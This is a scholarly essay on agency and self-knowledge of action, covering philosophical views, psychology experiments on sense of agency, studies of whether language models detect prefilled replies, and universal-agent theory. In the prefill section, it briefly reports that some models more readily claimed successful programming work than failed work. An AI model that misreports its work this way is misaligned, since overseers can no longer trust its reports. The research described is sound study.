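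Hedden thinks only decisions meet all three conditions. Jane can decide to ford the creek whether or not she would get across. On the theories of decision he finds attractive, a person's beliefs and desires determine which decisions she can make.

One of Hedden's examples shows how doubt about whether an action is one's own can distort a choice if we take the options to be events instead of decisions. A woman would like to stay home from church but believes that God punishes people who decide to miss church and forgives those who oversleep. Suppose that staying home is worth 10, going to church 0 and the punishment −50, and that if she stays home, there is a 90% chance that it will be because she overslept.

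| What she evaluates | Chance of punishment | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Staying home | 10% | 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 |
| Deciding to stay home | 100% | 10 − 50 = −40 |

Staying home looks better than church in the first row only because that row includes the mornings when she would not have chosen anything. If she evaluates the decision, it is clear what would have produced it.

Schwarz accepts this advantage but thinks decisions in the ordinary sense aren't secure enough. A decision to turn left is a psychological event, and someone could be unsure whether she had made it or exactly what she had decided. "Deciding to shoot" also fits too many of the marksman's choices. The robot's commands avoid both problems because they don't describe anything, psychological or physical.

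Hedden answers the demon case by saying that an agent isn't subject to the demands of rationality at all if a demon would stop them from making a certain decision. Koon (2020) objects to this in *Options Must Be External* with the case of a gambler who can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from deciding to jump, but he never considers jumping, and he buys the tickets. On Hedden's view, the angel's presence would exempt him from the demands of rationality, yet he clearly should have invested.

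Koon reports that Hedden later narrowed the excuse to agents who would be stopped from choosing what looks best to them. So Koon replaces the angel with an imp that would stop the gambler from investing. The gambler would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

Koon also gives a more general argument that our options depend partly on the outside world, and that we can be wrong about them. For any person, there could be another in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by a bus and has no time to do anything, and so has no options. If people in the same mental state always had the same options, nobody would ever have any. Koon proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements a person consciously controls, muscle by muscle, with mental faculties included.

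Koon admits that his account has a problem. Suppose the gambler buys lottery tickets while believing that he could have invested, when in fact the imp would have stopped him. He has taken his best real option, yet it seems we should still be able to criticise him. Koon thinks no account can avoid this kind of problem, because what people can do always depends on a future they can't be certain of.

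This is a good argument against Hedden, who wants options to be both really available and fixed by the agent's mind. It also counts against Schwarz's restriction to agents with full control, which would exclude the gambler with the angel. But the robot's design doesn't need that restriction in such cases, because the robot can rank all the commands on its list even if one of them is blocked. A robot with the gambler's choices would rank investing first and the woodchipper last, whatever the angel or the imp had planned. An engineer who knew about the imp would say that investing wasn't really available, but she would be describing what the robot could do, not the list it uses to decide.

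People often choose between options larger than motor commands. Someone in a restaurant chooses between pizza and pasta and leaves the movements of her tongue to lower-level processes. Schwarz thinks choosing at this level is usually harmless, because the risk that the kitchen has run out is about the same for both dishes.

Judgments about ability help determine which options a person has. According to *Options as mentalia* (2026), a person's options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that she takes to be feasible for herself. She might be able to imagine becoming a doctor and still not have it as an option, because her view of herself rules it out. If she is wrong about what she can do, she may never find out, because she won't try. A robot that kept every command on its list could at least discover by accident that one of them did more than it expected.

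### What the robot still has to find out

In Schwarz's design, the robot knows which command it has issued by issuing it, without having to feel or see anything move. It still has to find out whether the command worked, because choosing X2 may not even send a current if the battery is low.

An agent can't perceive beforehand whether a command will work. Someone who wakes up after surgery unsure whether she can raise her arms has to try, because a door knob would look just as easy to grab if the operation had failed. Schwarz suggests that agents could learn what their commands do by issuing them at random early in life. The robot might find that X2 moves its left arm but not its right arm or the table. It should then expect the same result next time, but leave some probability for failure.

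The robot may also see its arm go up and wonder whether the command raised it. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a technician has disconnected the arm, in which case he lifts it himself half the time. If the arm is connected, X2 always raises it. The robot issues X2 and the arm goes up. Its probability that the command was responsible is

(0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 18/19,

or about 95%. This is an ordinary hypothesis about authorship, with a prior and likelihoods. The robot can use a likelihood of 1 for the same reason as the woman with the numb arm after she had decided to raise it.

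The calculation depends on the robot's record of the command. If the record disappears and the robot knows only that its arm went up, it is in the same position as the woman with the notebook. It then has to use its habits to estimate how likely it is that it issued X2.

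## People and language models that misjudge whether they acted

The robot knows which command it has issued because choosing a command also records it. Many philosophers think people know their own actions in a similarly direct way, without watching themselves. Psychologists have made people misjudge what they did, for example by showing them a false picture of their hand, but it takes some care to say what these people got wrong.

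### Knowing what one is doing without looking

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe argued that people know without observation what they are intentionally doing. A woman writing her name on a blackboard with her eyes shut can say what she is writing, though she may have to open her eyes to find out whether the chalk has left a legible mark.

The claim covers only what she does intentionally, under the descriptions she has in mind. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is Smith's. "He is sawing Smith's plank" describes the same act, but he has to learn this the way anyone else would.

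Anscombe compared an agent's knowledge of her own action to a shopping list. A man shops from his list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, he should change his purchase, whereas a detective who wrote down butter should change his record. Similarly, when an agent's knowledge of her action doesn't match what she did, the mistake is in what she did. If Anscombe is right, someone who is acting normally doesn't need to notice an event and then form a hypothesis about whether she produced it.

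Donald Davidson's best-known counterexample, from his essay *Intending* (1978), is a man who presses hard while writing on a pad because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If it is, Davidson says, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

A defender of Anscombe can reply that the man knows something narrower, such as that he is pressing hard to make ten copies. Jill retreated in the same way, from "give drug A" to "give what is in the packet". If the claim is narrowed far enough, the man can't be wrong about it, but it then describes very little of what is happening on the pad.

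Sarah Paul defends the opposing view in *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009). She argues that a person knows what she is doing by inferring it from what she has decided to do and some idea of how reliably she does such things. The robot reasoned this way when it calculated a 95% probability that its command had raised its arm. On her view, Davidson's man is an easy case. If he thinks that pressing this hard works six times in ten, he should be 60% confident that he is making ten copies.

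On Paul's view, "I am doing this" can have a probability, which is the probability that a decision is having its intended result. She needs a separate account of how the agent knows what he decided. Anscombe and Paul agree that he doesn't have to watch his hand to know what he is doing. They disagree about how much he knows before he looks, and whether he needs evidence for that knowledge.

### Predicted and actual feedback

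Psychologists study a person's *sense of agency*, her experience or judgment of having produced an act or its effect. Their most widely accepted explanation is the *comparator model*. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will see and feel, then compares the prediction with the feedback. If they match, the movement feels like hers. A large enough mismatch weakens that feeling.

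*The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* traces the model to work on motor control by Chris Frith, Daniel Wolpert and their colleagues, and relates it to the older *reafference principle* of Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt. According to this principle, an animal corrects for the changes in sensation that its own movements should cause. This is why the room doesn't seem to move when we shift our eyes.

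The comparator checks whether the feedback is what the person's command should have produced. It has a copy of the command, so it doesn't have to work out whether she issued one. But a delay in the feedback can make her own movement seem foreign, and somebody else's movement will pass as hers if it happens to match what she was about to do.

In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects* (1998), Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod tested how well people can report their own movements. They asked people to draw a line straight ahead on a tablet. Participants couldn't see their hands, only the line, which appeared on a computer screen seen in a mirror. On some trials the computer turned the line left or right by up to 10 degrees. Participants had to steer their hands the other way to keep the visible line straight, and they succeeded.

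When asked which way their hands had gone, though, people greatly underestimated the correction. They tended to describe the line they had seen instead of the movement they had made. A 10-degree turn would put the hand about 3.5 cm to one side by the end of a 20 cm line.

The participants were therefore wrong about their own movements, not just the effects of those movements. Their motor systems had registered the mismatch, since they corrected for it, but the participants could report little of this. Still, they all knew that they were the ones drawing and that they were drawing a line.

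### A Bayesian model of presses and tones

Researchers often distinguish a *judgment of agency*, which they measure by asking people, from a more basic *feeling of agency*, which they have to measure indirectly. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* describes one indirect measure, *intentional binding*. When people make a voluntary movement that produces a tone a moment later, they perceive the movement and the tone as closer together in time than they were.

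In the original experiment, Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a button and hear a tone 250 milliseconds later. In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the hand twitch before the tone. In a third, the magnet clicked without moving anything. The press and the tone seemed closer together than they were, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart, and the click had little effect on the perceived timing. Haggard's group concluded that binding requires an intention.

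Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019), in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, explain the same results without giving intention a special role. They adapted a model of ventriloquism, in which an observer infers whether a voice and a moving mouth share a source. In their version, the observer infers whether a movement caused a tone.

Let *a* and *o* be the times at which the movement and the tone really occurred, and let *s*ₐ and *s*ₒ be the times at which the observer's senses register them. Let ξ be 1 if the movement caused the tone and 0 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule,

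P(*a*, *o*, ξ | *s*ₐ, *s*ₒ) ∝ P(*s*ₐ | *a*) × P(*s*ₒ | *o*) × P(*a*, *o* | ξ) × P(ξ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first two factors on the right are the likelihoods. Each is a bell curve, and the noisier the sense, the wider the curve. The other two factors make up the prior. P(ξ) is how likely the observer thought it was that the movement would cause the tone. P(*a*, *o* | ξ) says that if it does, the tone should follow after about 230 milliseconds, give or take 10, and that if it doesn't, the two times have nothing to do with each other.

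The observer chooses the most probable combination of *a*, *o* and ξ. If that combination has ξ = 0, she leaves the registered times unchanged. If it has ξ = 1, she adjusts both times to bring the interval between them closer to 230 milliseconds, and adjusts the noisier one more. We can calculate the adjustment for the average signals in Haggard's experiment, using the delays and noise levels that Legaspi and Toyoizumi took from his data.

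| | Movement registered | Tone registered | Interval registered | Interval perceived if ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | 6 ms | 265 ms | 259 ms | 230 ms |
| Magnetic twitch | 83 ms | 265 ms | 182 ms | 230 ms |

The observer makes the same inference in both cases, but she shortens the interval after a press and lengthens it after a twitch. The difference arises because people register the twitch later than they register a press. Legaspi and Toyoizumi suggest that the delay occurs because the brain had no command from which to predict the twitch.

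The model reproduces the pattern of results, but some of its parameters were free. Legaspi and Toyoizumi set the prior, P(ξ = 1), to 0.9 for the press and the twitch to fit the data, and chose 0.1 for the click, where the data hardly constrained it. To fit another experiment, in which background noise masked the tone, they lowered the prior from 0.9 to 0.6 and then 0.5 as the tone became harder to hear. They find this plausible, but it is odd for a prior to depend on how clear the evidence is. These values are better read as settings that make the model fit than as measurements of what the participants believed.

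They propose that the feeling of agency corresponds to the posterior's maximum height where ξ = 1. This peak is high when the interval is close to 230 milliseconds, the prior for causation is strong and the senses are precise. The probability that the movement caused the tone is a different quantity, the total of the posterior over the whole region where ξ = 1. Someone could be certain that her press caused the tone and still get a low score because she was unsure when either occurred.

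The variable ξ is 1 if the finger's movement caused the tone, whether the participant or the magnet moved the finger. The model predicts that people would have a stronger sense of agency over involuntary movements if they could judge the timing of those movements more precisely, and Legaspi and Toyoizumi propose this prediction as a test. An observer who wondered whether she had moved her finger would also need a variable for authorship.

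### Whether people allow for poor evidence

A Bayesian who is unsure whether a movement is hers should give unclear evidence less weight than clear evidence. Constant, Salomon and Filevich (2022), in *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, tested whether people's judgments of agency work this way. They tested 47 people and analysed data from the 40 for whom dim light made the task harder, as intended.

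Each participant bent and straightened an index finger behind a board, and a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement either at once or 70, 100 or 200 milliseconds late. The hand was brightly lit on half the trials and dim on the rest. After each of 480 movements, the participant rated her control over the virtual hand from 1 to 6. In each of the 200 trials of a second task, she made two movements, and the virtual hand copied only one of them with a delay. She said which movement she had felt more agency over, then rated her confidence in that answer.

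Longer delays lowered the ratings of control, but less so in dim light. According to the fitted slopes, a delay of 200 milliseconds lowered the rating by about 2 points when the hand was bright and about 1.2 when it was dim. This is consistent with people discounting poor evidence, but it isn't enough to show that they do.

Constant and colleagues therefore compared two models. In both, the participant perceives some delay *x* and decides that she lacks control if it is longer than a threshold *c*. The models differ in how they turn this into a rating. In the *second-order* model, the rating depends on the probability that her decision is right, which is

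Φ(|*x* − *c*| / σ),

where σ is the amount of noise in her perception and Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. In the *first-order* model, it depends only on the distance |*x* − *c*|.

Suppose the threshold is 100 milliseconds and she perceives a delay of 200. If the noise is 100 milliseconds in bright light and 200 in dim light, then under the second-order model her confidence that she lacked control is 84% in bright light and 69% in dim light. Under the first-order model, confidence depends on the distance between the perceived delay and the threshold, which is 100 milliseconds in both cases. According to this model, the slope is flatter in dim light because people rate dim trials only against other dim trials. Perceived delays vary more in dim light, so each step on the confidence scale has to cover a wider range of them.

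The first-order model fitted the control ratings better for 38 of the 40 participants. For the confidence ratings, the second-order model fitted better for 24 participants, the first-order model for 13, and neither was clearly better for the other three. People can therefore take the reliability of their evidence into account when they judge whether they were right about their agency, but they don't seem to do so when they rate the agency itself.

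Constant and colleagues preregistered the study, but not the comparison that the conclusion depends on. When they pooled everyone's ratings, the best first-order fit had 160 milliseconds of noise in both bright and dim light. With equal noise, the model predicts the same ratings in both, so this fit can't explain why the slopes differed. The individual fits may do better. Constant and colleagues also note that the lighting was easy to see, and that people might respond differently to noise they couldn't detect.

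The participants weren't necessarily mistaken, because they were asked how much control they had, and a degree of control isn't a degree of belief. A driver can be certain that she has only slight control of a car on ice. So we can't treat such a rating as a posterior probability of authorship. The participants were also judging an effect of their movements, since they always knew that they had moved their fingers and were rating how well the picture followed.

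The two models offer different explanations for why some people with schizophrenia attribute other people's actions to themselves, though neither paper tested patients. Legaspi and Toyoizumi suggest that the cause could be an abnormally strong prior for causation that doesn't adapt to circumstances. Constant and colleagues suggest that it could be very noisy signals combined with judgments that ignore the noise, which would produce extreme reports from poor evidence.

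### The shared cursor

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley came closer to testing mistakes about action itself in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). Their theory is that people infer that they caused an event when they thought about it shortly beforehand, the thought matches what happened, and no other cause is obvious. If so, the feeling of having willed something is an inference that could be wrong.

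In their experiment, about fifty students each shared a computer mouse with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Both rested their fingers on a small board attached to the mouse and slowly moved a cursor over a picture of many small objects. They stopped the cursor about every half-minute. After each stop, the student rated how much she had intended it, on a scale from allowing it to happen to intending to make it.

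Both wore headphones. The student heard music and occasional words, and believed that her partner heard something similar. But the partner sometimes heard instructions to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Her rating was higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

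In Bayesian terms, a student who thinks of a swan just before the cursor stops on one has some evidence that she stopped it, because this happens more often when she chooses the object than when her partner does. But the experimenters had arranged for the thought to come just before her partner stopped the cursor. Her reasoning might have been sensible given what she knew, and her conclusion wrong only because she was mistaken about the likelihoods.

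The result is weaker than it first appears. The average rating for these forced stops was only a little over the middle of the scale, so the students weren't confidently claiming them. They also had their fingers on the board, so a student who had just heard "swan" and felt the cursor drifting towards one may have helped it along. Her claim to have partly intended the stop would then have been true. Wegner and Wheatley found that when the partner wasn't forcing a stop, hearing a word did little to draw the cursor towards the object. This makes it less likely that the students started the movements, but it doesn't rule out that they joined in.

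Critics such as the philosopher Eddy Nahmias have also objected that people may rely on inference in such unusual conditions but not in ordinary life. Someone who can't tell her own push from her partner's lacks the information she normally uses. Even if she infers from her thoughts that she acted, she may not need to infer it when she picks up a cup.

### Whether the mistakes reach intention

A follower of Anscombe can accept nearly all of these results, since most of the errors concern something other than what the person was intentionally doing. The people drawing lines knew they were drawing lines but were wrong about the path of their hands, as the man with the saw was wrong about whose plank it was. The people pressing buttons knew they were pressing them, and the people with the virtual hand knew they were bending their fingers. Someone who gives the wrong explanation for choosing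 one coat over another still knows which coat she chose.

This is a fair description of what the experiments measured, so they don't refute Anscombe. But her claim was about knowing what one is *doing*, not only what one intends, so the defence is incomplete whenever an experimenter separates an intention from its result. If the woman with the numb arm decides to raise her hand and the stimulator is in control, "I am raising my hand" is false, however clear her intention is. Anscombe could say that the mistake is in the performance, as with the margarine, but the woman would still not know whether she was raising her hand.

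Knowing her intention helps the woman estimate how likely it is that she raised her hand, but she also needs her prior and what she knows about the stimulator. Paul's view describes this reasoning better than Anscombe's, even if Anscombe is right about how the woman knows her intention.

The shared-cursor result is harder for a defender of Anscombe to explain, because the students were rating what they had intended. If their ratings were literally true or false, some students reported an intention they never had. The defender can reply that the students gave their ratings after the cursor had stopped, whereas Anscombe was writing about what a person is doing now. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that our knowledge of a past intention depends on traces that can mislead us. Most doubts about authorship arise after the event, so they depend on those traces.

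### Replies that a language model did not write

In a language model, researchers can plant both the act and the trace of an intention. They can *prefill* a reply, writing some or all of it themselves and presenting it to the model as its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced such experiments in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes showing Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asking for the first word that came to mind, and prefilling an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked, the model usually said that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern of internal activity associated with the word while the model processed the sentence. The model now called the word an accident less often, and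 sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect, just as the students claimed fewer stops when the word came too late. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an inserted concept only about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could often detect an insertion but couldn't reliably say what it was.

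Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for the trace itself in another model, Llama-3.1-70B. When asked to think of a food, the model chooses one before it writes anything and stores the choice in its representation of the question. When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced that representation with one from a question about haggis, the model reported that an answer it had chosen itself was prefilled. They produced such false alarms in all eight topics they tried. They could also hide real prefills. In five topics, the model had given a probability of 56% to 99% that its answer was prefilled, and changing the stored choice to match the prefilled text cut this to 16% in one topic and below 1% in the others. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model was evidently judging by comparing the text with the stored choice, and its judgment was only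 as reliable as that record. This is closer to Paul's inference than to Anscombe's knowledge without observation.

Other clues can affect the verdict too. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of prefills that contradicted its usual preferences, depending on where the text was inserted, and never disowned text it had written. More explicit prompting raised detection to 95% for altered reasoning. But some models were more likely to claim successful programming work than failed work, and hidden formatting tags left by the testing software revealed some prefills. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a test that asked an image-processing model to name the main object in a picture. The model accepted a correct prefilled answer as intended in 97% of trials and rejected an unrelated one in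 99%, and inserting a concept didn't reliably change this. The model hadn't written the correct answers either, but they were what it would have said, so their content couldn't reveal that they were prefilled.

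## Universal agents that mark their outputs by rule or learn to predict them

A language model reads its own earlier replies the same way it reads the rest of the conversation. Unless something marks those replies as its own, it learns from them as it would from any other text. Theorists who design idealised agents have tried two ways of handling this. In the first, a rule marks every output as an intervention, so the agent never treats it as evidence. In the second, the agent predicts its outputs along with its observations and learns what its outputs are evidence of.

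### A program that believes its own guesses

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a program that learned by watching experts can go wrong when it starts to act. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A program watches many games but doesn't see inside a box until the expert opens it. It learns that experts open each box half the time, and that whoever opens a box finds the prize.

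The program predicts well when it watches the expert. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has chosen, it is certain that the chosen box holds the prize. Suppose the program then plays the game itself, copying the expert by picking each box half the time. If it conditions on its own pick as it did on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a *self-delusion*. The correct probability is still 1/2, which the program would get by treating its pick as an intervention.

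A frog would soon expose that mistake, but outcomes aren't always so clear. The next example is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. A fairly good expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a program that has learned from this expert starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being best, then happens to pull arm 3. We can use these figures to calculate the probability it then gives to arm 3 being best.

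| | If it takes its own pull as evidence | If it treats the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After pulling, before the outcome | 60% | 20% |
| After the arm pays | 82% | 43% |
| After the arm doesn't pay | 33% | 8% |

In the left-hand column, the program assigns a higher probability to arm 3 being the best after losing on it than it did before pulling it. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each pull of arm 3 multiplies its odds over any other arm by six, while a loss divides them by only three. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds, and the probability assigned to arm 3 could keep rising even if the program lost every time.

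Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for twenty rounds per run. The version that learned from its own pulls settled on the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a bad arm in the other two. The version that treated its pulls as interventions tried more arms at first, but in all three runs it was pulling the best arm nearly every time by the last five rounds. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic explains it.

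Ortega and colleagues applied the same analysis to language models. Someone who writes that a restaurant has cheeseburgers on the menu usually knows what is on the menu. If a model makes up that sentence and then processes it as though a knowledgeable person had written it, the model's guess counts as evidence that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers. The problem arises only when the people who wrote the training text knew a fact that the model lacks. If the conversation already reveals the fact, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, and they expected the difference to be small whenever the surrounding text is informative.

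### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun had already proposed a remedy in 2010, which they called the *Bayesian control rule*. Each hypothesis describes both how an informed expert would act and how the world would respond. The agent picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling, the random draw that Ortega and Braun later used for the box with the green and red lights, and does what that hypothesis's expert would do. It then changes the weight of every hypothesis *p* using only the response:

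new weight of *p* ∝ old weight of *p* × P(response | history, action, *p*).

The probability that *p* gave to the action itself is missing from this formula, because the action is marked as an intervention.

The rule works only if something identifies which events are the agent's actions. This is easy for a program that stores its actions and observations separately, but not for a model that reads a single stream of words. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word as a different symbol when it is marked as an intervention. With a vocabulary of two words, this raises the number of possible three-word histories from eight to 64, and the model has to learn what follows each of them.

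They propose training the model by letting it act, asking an expert what he would have done in its place, and scoring the probability it gave to the expert's answer. In general, recordings of experts aren't enough, because once the model acts differently from the expert, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

In the gambling example, omitting a mark is much worse than adding one by mistake. If the program's own pull lacks a mark, it reasons as in the left-hand column of the table. If an expert's pull is marked by mistake, the program ignores the evidence in the expert's choice and learns only from whether the arm paid. It then learns more slowly but isn't misled, because an arm pays equally often whoever pulls it.

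In the barometer example, by contrast, the visitor's hypotheses differed on whether the weather would follow a reading that somebody had set, so a mistaken mark made her use the wrong likelihoods for the weather.

The prefilled replies in the last section are also marked wrongly, since the conversation's format attributes a researcher's words to the model. If the researcher chose those words because of something the model didn't know, they are evidence about it, but an agent following the control rule would ignore that evidence. The agent also couldn't discover the error. Whether the mark is correct isn't one of its hypotheses, and so no evidence could lower the probability that the mark is correct.

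### Ortega's universal imitator

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds a universal agent on the rule that actions are not evidence. He starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method of prediction, which averages the predictions of all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In Ortega's version, each program writes a complete history, including the agent's actions. The agent acts by continuing the history as the currently plausible programs would, and it has no built-in reward to maximise.

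Once actions no longer count as evidence, though, the agent may never learn how to act. Ortega's example is a list of questions and answers with the last answer left blank. The earlier answers came from the world, so they are evidence, but the agent has to write the last one. One program might continue the pattern in every answer, while another continues it only in answers from the world and produces nonsense in the agent's. Both predict the earlier answers equally well, and the agent's own answers can't count as evidence against the second.

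Ortega solves this by making the agent settle on an answer without knowing whether it will have to give that answer itself. At each gap, a mechanism he calls the *gate* randomly decides whether the agent or the world writes next. The odds can depend on the history the agent has seen, but the result must be independent of what the world would write. The agent therefore has to use the same rule in both cases. It treats an answer written by the world as an observation, while its own answer is marked as an intervention once it is complete.

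Ortega then compares the agent's answers with what the world would have written in the same gaps. Let *r* be an upper limit on the odds that a gap goes to the agent, and let *w* be the prior weight of the program that describes the world. If the world's answer to each question is fixed and not random, the expected number of wrong answers in an infinite history is at most

*r* × ln(1/*w*).

Suppose the world's program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, as a program of 100 bits might. With a fair coin, *r* is 1, and the agent should make no more than about 69 mistakes in total. If nine gaps in ten go to the agent, *r* is 9 and the limit rises to about 624.

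The proof has two steps. First, the agent's prior includes the world's program, so its predictions of what the world writes can be worse than that program's by only a limited total amount. Second, the coin is independent of the answers, so the agent's errors in the gaps it fills can't be much larger than its errors in the gaps the world fills.

The result is about imitation, and Ortega says it guarantees neither high reward nor safety. If the world supplied bad examples, the agent would learn to follow them. The proof also fails if the agent can tell beforehand who will write. In an ordinary chat, a marker shows the model that its turn has begun, so the proof doesn't seem to apply there, although Ortega thinks his account fits language models unusually well. The agent is also an ideal that no computer could run, because no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

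In the barometer essay, Ortega asked whether a subject must learn, as a Bayesian hypothesis, which events are her actions. His new agent doesn't learn this, because the interface determines which events are its actions. The gate is there partly to stop the agent from finding a pattern in how they are assigned. The agent is uncertain about authorship only before an answer is written, because the label then shows who wrote it.

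### Predicting actions and percepts together

The program with the two boxes became deluded because, in all its hypotheses, whoever opened a box knew where the prize was. We can add the hypothesis that the chooser is guessing, and give the informed chooser and the guesser a prior of 1/2 each. After the program chooses a box and conditions on everything, including its own choice, its probability of finding the prize is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. This is too high, but the first time it finds a frog instead of the prize, it rules out an informed chooser, and from then on it correctly expects the prize half the time.

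The agent learned from the outcomes that its choices were uninformed, so nobody had to mark them as interventions. But it learned nothing about who was choosing, because the evidence would have been the same if somebody else had been guessing, as in the urn game.

Guessing is easy to describe, but a capable agent's choices depend on everything it has learned. A hypothesis that predicts those choices has to describe the agent, including the hypotheses the agent considers. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives some weight to the true hypothesis. Without a grain of truth, the usual proofs that a Bayesian will learn to predict correctly don't apply.

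The design of AIXI, the universal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, stipulates which events are its actions, just as a chess program's design does. AIXI doesn't predict its own actions. Its hypotheses are computable environments that receive actions from outside and return *percepts*, each consisting of an observation and a reward. It chooses the course of action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains it.

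Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct alternative, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂…, where each *a* is an action and each *e* is the percept that follows. To plan, it uses the conditional probabilities

P(*e*ₜ | *a*₁*e*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁*e*ₜ₋₁*a*ₜ).

An action now raises the weight of every hypothesis that made it likely, so the agent learns from its own behaviour, as in evidential decision theory.

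Researchers had usually assumed without proof that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail in a very simple world, where the percept always repeats the agent's last action. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's model never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action. AIXI's model, by contrast, can learn this rule whatever the actions are.

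The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions and that their sequence is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions this way because joint AIXI's choices also lie outside its hypothesis class, but they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. The failure also depends on Solomonoff's method leaving some probability unassigned, which it does because a program may stop producing output. If we rescale the predictions at every step so that they sum to one, the model learns any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. It isn't known whether this also holds for environments that involve chance. Joint AIXI therefore lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, but nobody has shown that it would behave badly.

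Wyeth and Hutter also mention a third model, which keeps the joint hypotheses but changes their weights only in response to percepts. This is Ortega's update, apart from a technical difference in which programs count as hypotheses. They show that it always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's model gives them, and that the same holds for joint AIXI's model. An agent can therefore have hypotheses about its own actions without counting those actions as evidence, and still keep AIXI's guarantee of learning to predict its percepts.

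### Agents that can predict themselves

A universal agent needs some way to include itself among its hypotheses. In theory, it could use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering borderline questions at random. For example, if a program queries the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then does the opposite, the oracle can give each answer with equal probability. The program then produces each output half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

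Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives such an oracle to an agent that predicts actions and percepts together. The agent's hypotheses can now describe its own policy, so standard theorems imply that it will learn to predict the history it produces. It chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones, rather than assuming that it will carry out whatever plan looks best now.

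Learning to predict its own actions is useful to an agent when something might interfere with it. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them, and every plan would include behaving properly. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 10, wrecking it is worth −50, and the robot wrecks half the irradiated rooms it enters. AIXI would value going in at 10. Wyeth's agent would learn from its record and value going in at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20, so it would stay out.

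Wyeth represents interference as a function that takes the action the agent selects and returns the action that occurs. If the function's output doesn't depend on the selected action, no choice is better than any other. If noise occasionally substitutes another action but the selected one is still the most likely, the agent should select the action it wants. Wyeth's agent chooses correctly in both cases.

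This kind of agent does not cope with a function that always swaps two actions. If it wants to go left, it selects "left", goes right, and does the same the next time. Its history contains only the actions that occurred, and it chooses as though whatever it selects will be the action that occurs. Schwarz's robot would learn to deal with the swap, as it did with crossed wires, but only if its record of commands survived the radiation.

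Self-doubt can also make an agent worse off. In an example that Wyeth calls "Sink or swim", an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it would choose to sink, jumping in is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

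If the agent planned the whole trip in advance, it would get into the water, but it would ignore the possibility of something taking over its actions halfway. Wyeth thinks some such trade-off may be unavoidable. He offered a proof that an agent with enough trust in itself will act almost optimally in deterministic environments, but has since marked the proof as broken.

He also compares an agent that has a single model of its whole history with one that has separate models of its policy and its environment. If both use a reflective oracle, each gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. With enough evidence, an agent that starts out treating itself as separate from the world can therefore come to predict as though it were part of the world, and vice versa. But the fixed fraction may be tiny, so the starting assumption can still determine what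 an agent does early on or in a situation that arises only once.

### When a choice is news about other agents

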